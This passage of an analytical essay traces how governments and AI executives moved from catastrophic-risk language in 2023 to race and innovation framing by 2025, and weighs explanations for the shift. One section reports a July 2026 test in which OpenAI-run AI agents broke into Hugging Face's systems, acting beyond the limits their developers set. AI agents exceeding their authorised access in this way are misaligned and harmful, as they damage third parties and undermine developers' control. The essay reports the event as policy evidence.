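The average rate falls by 3.1. Changed wording accounts for 1.45 of that. The other 1.65, or 53 per cent, comes from the less worried party talking more, so anyone who saw only the two averages would probably overestimate how much less worried politicians had become.

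The split depends partly on the formula's use of averages. Using the old shares and the new rates instead, changed wording would account for 1.6 and changed speakers for 1.5. With the new shares and the old rates, the figures would be 1.3 and 1.8. The formula's results lie halfway between these. It would be unwise to claim from this example that either effect was clearly larger.

The choice of groups matters even more. The difference between Sunak and Starmer counts as changed wording if "the British prime minister" is treated as one speaker, and as a change of speaker if they are treated as two. But treating them as two is difficult because the formula needs a rate for each speaker at both dates, and Starmer gave no speeches as prime minister in 2023, while Sunak gave none in 2025. One remedy is to use what people said before they took office. For example, Vance was a US senator in 2023,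 so an analyst could compare his remarks on AI in the Senate with his speech in Paris.

Von der Leyen's speeches are evidence of changed wording, and the two vice presidents' speeches of changed speakers, but a handful of speeches is too few to calculate the shares in the formula. Estimating how much each effect contributed would require collecting every official speech on AI.

### What AI executives wrote

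Following the same people over time removes the composition effect. Pérez-Urbina did this with seven AI executives and investors, using two texts by each. He marked whether each sentence supported or contradicted what he calls the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", an excessive trust in technology as the answer to complex social problems. He also marked how the writer responded to concerns, for instance by admitting a risk, dismissing it or proposing a technical fix.

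He then converted the marks into rates per 1,000 words, gave double weight to the most forceful kinds of statement, and subtracted the score against the doctrine from the score for it. In his example, a text with 10 points for and 5 against has an adherence score of 5. A second measure, balance, divides the smaller score by the sum of the two, so it ranges from 0 (completely one-sided) to 0.5 (perfectly balanced). The same text has a balance of 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33.

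Adherence rose for five of the seven authors, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Sundar Pichai of Google went from a balanced and slightly critical text in 2020 to a strongly favourable one in 2025. The investor Vinod Khosla moved from neutral in 2017 to strongly favourable in 2024. Sam Altman's score rose sharply between two texts from 2024. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, was the only author whose score fell after ChatGPT's launch.

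These results are weak evidence of a shift from caution to enthusiasm. If each author's figure had been equally likely to rise or fall, five or more of the seven would have risen about 23 per cent of the time. Only Pichai and Khosla wrote one text before ChatGPT's launch and one after it, so the other authors' texts cannot be used to measure a change across the launch. The texts also had different purposes. Dario Amodei's 2023 text explains Anthropic's safety policy, while his 2024 essay describes what could go right. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect the audience or the occasion rather than a change of conviction.

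He also points out that four of the five texts that did most to play down concerns appeared after ChatGPT. But ten of his 14 texts appeared after ChatGPT, so five chosen at random would include at least four of those ten 55 per cent of the time.

In 13 of the 14 texts, by his reading, the author acknowledged some risk and then justified it, managed it or proposed to solve it in a way that favoured technology. The exception was Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which acknowledged no concerns. Executives could therefore keep mentioning risk while becoming more enthusiastic, and a count of risk words would miss the change. In Paris, von der Leyen similarly affirmed the need for safety and immediately promised less red tape.

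### Which explanations come too late

Several changes came before January 2025, so an explanation that begins in 2025 can account only for later ones. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on general-purpose models in 2023. France had dropped "safety" from the name of its summit by May 2024, and G7 leaders stopped naming specific severe dangers that June.

The change of US administration best explains the later American texts. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day, and Vance's speech was unlike Harris's. The new administration may also have influenced Europe. Vance told the Paris audience that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening the rules on its companies, and Macron's wish to "resynchronize" implies that Europe was adjusting to somebody else. Starmer's plan is harder to attribute to the new administration, since he launched it a week before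 Trump took office and work on it had begun months earlier. He might have anticipated Trump's policies after the November election, but the plan's focus on growth also suited a new government with little money to spend.

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. Pérez-Urbina includes the release among the pressures that made Western innovation seem urgent. It fits von der Leyen's speech three weeks later, because a strong model from a little-known Chinese company suggested that countries behind the leaders could catch up. She praised open-source AI and insisted that the race was "far from over", although she did not mention DeepSeek. Because the release and the inauguration fell on the same day, their timing is not evidence of which mattered more. The release cannot explain Starmer's speech, Sullivan's speech or anything earlier, because they came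 before it.

Industry lobbying began early enough to have contributed to the change. The French company Mistral was influential when France changed its position in 2023, and industry witnesses were prominent in the Senate's first AI hearings. Companies liked the result in 2025, though their approval doesn't show that lobbying caused it. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's remarks "a much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

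Companies also lobbied for both stricter and lighter regulation. Altman asked senators for a new agency in 2023 and for light regulation in 2025, so OpenAI could have encouraged first the alarm and then the enthusiasm. Showing that lobbying explains the change would require evidence of which companies changed their demands, when they did so, and which officials listened. The published evidence is better on companies' demands and their timing than on which officials listened.

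Pérez-Urbina suggests another explanation, starting in 2023, in which the success of safety language provoked a reaction. He notes that 18 of the 19 powerful executives and investors on his initial list had not signed the pause letter, and that several later began to dismiss or minimise concerns. Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 is a clear example of the reaction. But not signing the letter is poor evidence of it, because Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis were among the 18 and all signed the extinction statement two months after the letter.

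The absence of a visible disaster could have gradually reduced leaders' concern throughout the period. Leaders who warned of catastrophe in 2023 then saw companies release one model after another without a catastrophe. Von der Leyen noted that developers had released three new generations of more powerful models since the first summit. This explanation is plausible but difficult to test with texts from 2023 to 2025, because no AI catastrophe had happened in 2023 either, and concern was rising then. If the explanation is right, official concern should return after a serious and well-publicised incident, even among leaders who had dismissed it.

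### A test in September 2026

Something close to such an incident happened in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Fortune's August article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. No deaths were reported, so it was far from a catastrophe, but it gave politicians a real example of AI systems acting outside the limits their developers had set.

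Official language changed about ten weeks later. On 25 September the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel between the two countries for AI incidents, according to Axios (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and which no court can enforce. Its main provisions are internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

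Trump was president both when the United States pursued "dominance" in 2025 and when it signed this accord, so a change of president cannot explain the difference. The order of events supports the view that leaders had found it easier to ignore catastrophic risk without a visible incident. But this is a single case, and the attack may have influenced Trump indirectly. On 12 September Amodei had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the speed of progress, and Altman agreed with him. Trump may have responded to the companies as much as to the attack.

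The new wording also expressed less concern than it might seem to. "Superintelligence" describes a system's capability, not the harm it could do, and it isn't on the catastrophic-risk list. Trump had said in his July 2025 speech that he disliked the word "artificial", so "super intelligence" may partly be his preferred name for AI. His other remarks also suggest less concern. By mid-September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. On the day he signed the accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

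The incident channel and the auditors are therefore better evidence of concern than the name, though both are weaker than the legal reporting duties that Trump abolished in January 2025.

The term "super intelligence" has continued to spread. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. China has been slower to adopt the term. Its statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. A count of "super intelligence" would include the American name for the talks but not the Chinese one, although both refer to the same meetings.

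## Was the agreement of 2023 ever deep?

Governments agreed in 2023 that advanced AI could do great harm, and rival states named some of the same dangers. The agreement had some substance, but it was shallow because few governments made real sacrifices to prevent those dangers.

Without a definition, anyone can call an agreement deep while it lasts and shallow once it ends. Four tests make the question more exact.

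| Test | Evidence of depth | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement names specific risks | Texts describe a danger closely enough for someone to look for it | Texts mention "safety" or "risks" in general |
| Its parties accept costs | Governments restrict their own companies or give up an advantage | Governments pay for research and leave restraint to companies |
| It survives a change of government | Successors with other priorities keep the commitments | The commitments end with the leaders who made them |
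| Private views match public ones | Internal papers or candid conversations show the same worry | Officials treat the worry as secondary when they speak privately |

The most informative test is whether governments gave anything up to address the danger, because naming it required no sacrifice. Whether they believed in private what they said in public is the hardest to test, since governments tend to keep their internal papers closed for decades.

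### Did rival states fear the same things?

The best evidence of real agreement is that China and the United States signed the same text at Bletchley, a year after Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips. Besides deliberate misuse, the declaration warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that do not do what people want.

The texts with the most supporters were the vaguest. The G7's code and the Seoul ministers' statement describe specific dangers, such as models that copy themselves, but China signed neither. China and the rest of the General Assembly did support the UN resolution of March 2024. A government could support that resolution without fearing a catastrophe, because the text describes safe, secure and trustworthy AI as "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", and adds human rights, privacy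 and sustainable development.

For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), Wasil and Durgin collected public statements from both countries about extreme AI risks. They first searched for the usual Chinese term for AGI, then used the results to find further search terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They followed a similar procedure for American statements. They prioritized officials, senior academics, people at leading AI companies and likely government advisers.

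Some of the Chinese statements are older than ChatGPT. In 2020 Bingxing Fang, who directs a network security laboratory at Guangzhou University, wrote that AI systems defending a "right to survive" could end up fighting humans. In 2024 a national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards told AI providers to be cautious with any model able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". The G7 and Biden's officials had listed self-replication as a risk in autumn 2023. The committee may have borrowed the idea from them, but it had no obvious diplomatic reason to put it in a domestic standard.

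The same standard is much more exact about speech. A provider must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" content three times in a row or five times in a day, but for self-replicating models it need only pay attention and be cautious.

The collection can't show how common such views were, because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risk. They say they did not try to be systematic or to describe the debate about how likely that risk is. Their American statements on safety come from two witnesses at a Senate hearing and nine members of Congress, and none come from the White House. The survey of Congress in 2026 found only about 20 members who took AGI seriously.

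The nine members also differed in how strongly they spoke. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King wrote in 2024 that some risks from AI "could have catastrophic effects". Another group of four, led by Chuck Schumer, asked congressional committees to work out how likely AGI was and how large its risks would be, which suggests they hadn't made up their minds.

### Who accepted a cost?

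Britain gave its taskforce £100 million in new funding to work on a new problem, and several other governments then set up institutes. But the sum was only a little over 1 per cent of what Microsoft invested in OpenAI in the same months. A testing institute also doesn't restrict anyone unless someone has the power to act on its results.

In 2023, scientists from China and the West proposed more demanding commitments than those in the Bletchley Declaration, which contains no spending target and no red lines. In a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund independent safety research in at least the same proportion. They also proposed "clear red lines", with immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one.

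The reporting duties Biden imposed were the firmest measure any government took that autumn. American companies had to give up some secrecy and do some paperwork, but they could still go ahead with the training runs they reported. Washington had already accepted a larger economic cost to compete with China when its export controls on chips kept American firms out of part of a valuable market.

### The French, German and Italian paper

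France, Germany and Italy signed the Bletchley Declaration in early November 2023. On 10 November, Euractiv (2023) reported that France, backed by Germany and Italy, opposed any regulation of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products run) in the EU's AI Act. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint "non-paper", an informal document setting out a diplomatic position.

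Italy, France and Germany accepted the need for "a comprehensive regulation of AI systems" in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). For foundation models, they wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Companies would publish technical sheets listing their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. There would be no sanctions at first, and later only for repeated breaches.

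The three governments also departed from the Bletchley Declaration on the source of the danger. The declaration had attributed the potential for catastrophic harm to the capabilities of frontier models. Less than three weeks after signing it, the three governments wrote that the risks come from how people apply AI systems, not from "the technology itself". That view is reasonable for a hiring program, which does no harm until an employer uses it, but it doesn't fit well with a model that might deceive its developers during testing, before anyone has applied it.

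They even used one of that autumn's agreements, the G7's Hiroshima process, to argue against binding rules on the severe risks it listed. They proposed a code of conduct that would follow the process's voluntary principles instead.

Commercial interest explains part of this. Kraus points out that Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs and a founding member of Emmanuel Macron's party. O warned in 2023 that the AI Act "could kill Mistral" if complying cost too much.

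France, Germany and Italy broke no commitment by opposing binding rules for the most capable models, because nobody at Bletchley had promised a law. Their opposition also failed, and the AI Act as adopted places binding duties on the developers of those models. The EU as a whole therefore does better on the cost test than it would have if the three governments had prevailed.

### Innovation as the "north star"

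Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the US Senate, gave his main speech on AI on 21 June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement. The prepared text, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, includes the line "Innovation must be our north star". By a new hand count, it uses "innovation" more than 20 times and uses no term from the catastrophic-risk list.

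He wanted safety partly for the sake of innovation, arguing that if people thought AI was developing unsafely, it would "stifle or even halt innovation altogether". He also warned that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead of us and set the rules of the game". Both arguments would have fit in with those made in 2025.

Schumer mentioned "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether" and included "guarding against doomsday scenarios" among ten subjects for expert forums, but he never put catastrophe first. The later change is therefore much smaller when measured from his speech than from the extinction statement.

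### What survived new governments?

British policy survived the change of government fairly well. Labour ministers renamed the institute that Rishi Sunak's government had founded, but kept it and its work on weapons and cyberattacks. In the United States, Donald Trump ended the reporting duties Biden had imposed on his first day in office, but kept a testing centre.

The American result is weak evidence of how deep the agreement of 2023 was. Trump abandoned the executive order based on it, but he has also been willing to abandon commitments that governments had put years of work into. In his first term, as Kraus notes, he left or moved to leave the Paris climate agreement, the Iran nuclear deal and the World Health Organization.

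Talks with China stopped and later resumed. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told PBS that he and his Chinese counterpart had prepared a proposal for direct talks on AI risk, which led to a first session in Geneva in 2024. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan calls this the two countries' first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). After leaving office, he was still urging Trump and Xi to reach a similar agreement, and the two countries did not announce a new dialogue until September 2026.

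### What did Biden's officials say in private?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* repeats a claim that Biden administration officials always came back to China in private, and that nothing else mattered to them. If this is true, the public concern about safety in 2023 was largely for show.

The claim comes from a single column, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen published two days before Trump's inauguration. They wrote that "every background conversation we had with President Biden's high command came back to China". These were interviews in which the reporters agreed not to name the officials, and the column does not describe any internal meeting or document.

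The most damaging sentence, "Nothing else matters, they basically said", is the reporters' own summary and appears in the column without quotation marks. Transformer left out "basically", which makes the sentence read more like something an official said. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also cites the column as evidence that a race narrative has taken hold. Because these accounts rely on the same column, they count as one source for the claim.

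Other parts of the column do not fit the summary. VandeHei and Allen acknowledge that the officials also talked about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs. Sullivan, speaking on the record, warned of "extremely powerful and lethal weapons" becoming widely available. He said, "I personally am not an AI doomer," and thought Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI.

The investor Marc Andreessen had a very different impression from his own talks with Biden's officials. The column quotes him calling the talks "absolutely horrifying" and reports his fear that the officials would strangle AI start-ups. He probably would not have feared this if they had spoken only about beating China. Sullivan remembered the tone of a conversation with Andreessen quite differently. Officials may have stressed different worries to different listeners, which would make any one account of their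 private views unreliable.

Officials were open about their concern over China. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan says he took office in 2021 believing that China was determined to surpass the United States. The administration announced its chip controls in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the administration's aim as "competitive coexistence", which meant keeping American advantages while avoiding war. Officials' private and public views on China seem to have matched. It is still unknown whether they worried more about a catastrophe or about losing to China, and a reporters' paraphrase is not enough to show which.

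### Is the race with China a Western story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had signed the pause letter, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that talk of an AI race went far beyond the facts. He was disputing the claim that the United States and China are racing towards AI so powerful that the winner would gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. An article in Transformer by one of his co-authors presents the evidence.

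American companies were already citing competition with China before 2023. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on technology such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) found that the "beat China" message came largely from inside the industry.

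China's published plans put little emphasis on AGI. Its AI+ initiative concentrates on using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) makes the milder criticism that the race framework oversimplifies both countries' goals.

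The strongest reply is that rivalry over AI doesn't require both sides to want AGI. China announced in 2017 that it meant to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and American alarm began with that plan. In Mollenkamp's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, the former diplomat Stephan Lang argues that countries that adopt American AI may also adopt American ideas about privacy and the role of government. He says China's government uses data to monitor its citizens. On this view, the contest is over whose technology the world uses.

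Public plans are also imperfect evidence of what a government intends, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh concedes that a leader in AI might at some point be able to keep its advantage indefinitely. A cautious official could reasonably plan for that possibility before China showed any sign of pursuing it.

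The critique is therefore convincing about a race to AGI but much less so about competition in general. It also makes 2023 look less like a starting point, since Ted Cruz warned a Senate hearing about "ceding leadership" in AI to China and Russia in autumn 2016. The safety language of 2023 was added to an older rivalry without replacing it.

### Does racing drive deregulation?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, explains how governments could abandon safety rules they sincerely wanted. Suppose two countries would rather both keep their rules than both drop them, but each most fears being the only one to keep them. Each then has a reason to scrap its rules first, and both end up less safe. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind this, that nations must give up safety oversight to win the race.

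If he is right about the mechanism, a government that failed the cost test may still have been sincerely worried in 2023 but unwilling to act alone.

Abiri argues that the sacrifice doesn't even pay, because it rests on three false assumptions:

- A lead lasts. He answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.
- Rules slow innovation down. He thinks clear rules often help companies and attract investment.
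- Speed without safeguards makes a country more secure. He expects it to help hostile states with propaganda, put biological weapons within more people's reach, and eventually lead to AI that nobody can control.

Companies have used the argument. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests on powerful models, a website funded by Andreessen's firm warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

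The best objection is that the race has also produced regulation. Biden's officials put strict controls on chip exports because of China, and in 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the race to argue for tighter ones. China competes while closely regulating what chatbots may say. Trump's officials also had reasons besides the race to dislike AI rules, including hostility to European regulation of American companies. Racing seems to weaken rules that slow a country's own developers and strengthen rules that slow its rivals. That is narrower than general deregulation, but the safety rules of 2023 were rules on domestic developers.

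Abiri's figures on the shrinking gap describe past leads that vanished, but they can't rule out a future lead that lasts. Amadori and colleagues describe experts who expect AI to start improving itself, after which a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could catch up. But that scenario depends on the leader keeping control of its systems, which is a reason for more testing.

### One word, several dangers

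A third reading is that elites agreed on the word "safety" in 2023 but not on what it meant. Schumer's framework used "security" alone to cover hostile governments, criminals, American leadership and truck drivers' jobs. The Chinese standard that warned of self-replicating models also counted content that "violates core Socialist values" as a security risk. Guo and Zhang found that "safety" was associated with different words in EU, American and Chinese texts, although their American result rests on very little text.

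Amadori and colleagues sort experts into three camps, which help to explain how people could share the word "safety" but mean different things by it. The "dominance" camp expects whoever first builds superintelligence to overpower everyone else, so safety would mean that the right country wins. The "extinction" camp expects superintelligence to escape control, so safety would mean that nobody builds it before people can control it. The "replacement" camp expects large changes to work, wealth and media, but no new world order and no end of humanity, so safety would mean protecting workers and voters. The scheme is only suggestive when applied to officials, because Amadori and colleagues sorted experts rather than governments and acknowledge that many people hedge between camps.

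Still, the first two camps agree about how powerful AI will become and how soon, but differ over whether its makers can control it. An official could therefore move from warning of catastrophe to promising dominance by changing that one belief, or by holding both fears and switching which one they talk about.

Republicans attacked the word "safety" for being too broad. Kraus reports that in April 2025 Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship about race and gender.

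The later agreement on winning the race looks no deeper. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) found that American leaders agreed on the need to win but on little else. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said the country still needed a "metric for winning". Mollenkamp shows Republicans citing the race to support coal power and lighter regulation, and Democrats citing it to oppose selling chips to China. In January 2026 Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that "we just keep saying it" without a strategy.

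### What each reading predicts

| Reading | Prediction for the wording after 2023 | What fits | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement was real | Governments keep naming severe dangers and describe them more exactly | The Seoul ministers did so in 2024, and China's domestic framework did in 2025 | The Paris and New Delhi texts name no severe danger, and Seoul's promise on thresholds produced no public proposal |
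| The agreement was thin | Severe dangers disappear once they become inconvenient, and nobody explains why | They disappeared from the summit texts and the G7 leaders' statements | The Seoul text was more specific than Bletchley's, and the EU turned its concern into law |
| Governments shared only a word | Governments drop or redefine "safety" but keep the dangers that each had in mind | Britain and the United States renamed their institutes and kept testing for weapons and cyberattacks | The summit texts lost those shared dangers as well as the disputed word |

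The explanation that governments shared the word "safety" but not its meaning fits national policy best. London and Washington dropped bias and misinformation, the most disputed parts of "safety", and kept the parts that interested their security officials. The explanation that the agreement was thin fits the joint texts better. The two are compatible, because a government with its own meaning for "safety" has little reason to defend another government's meaning in a declaration.

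The strongest evidence of a real agreement comes from the six months between Bletchley and Seoul, when ministers described the dangers more precisely. But Biden and Sunak were both still in office, so the agreement had not yet had to survive without its sponsors.

All three predictions also come from people who already know what happened, so it is easy to word them to fit. The Seoul promise on thresholds is less open to that problem because the ministers set the task and deadline themselves. It is some evidence that the agreement was not deep.
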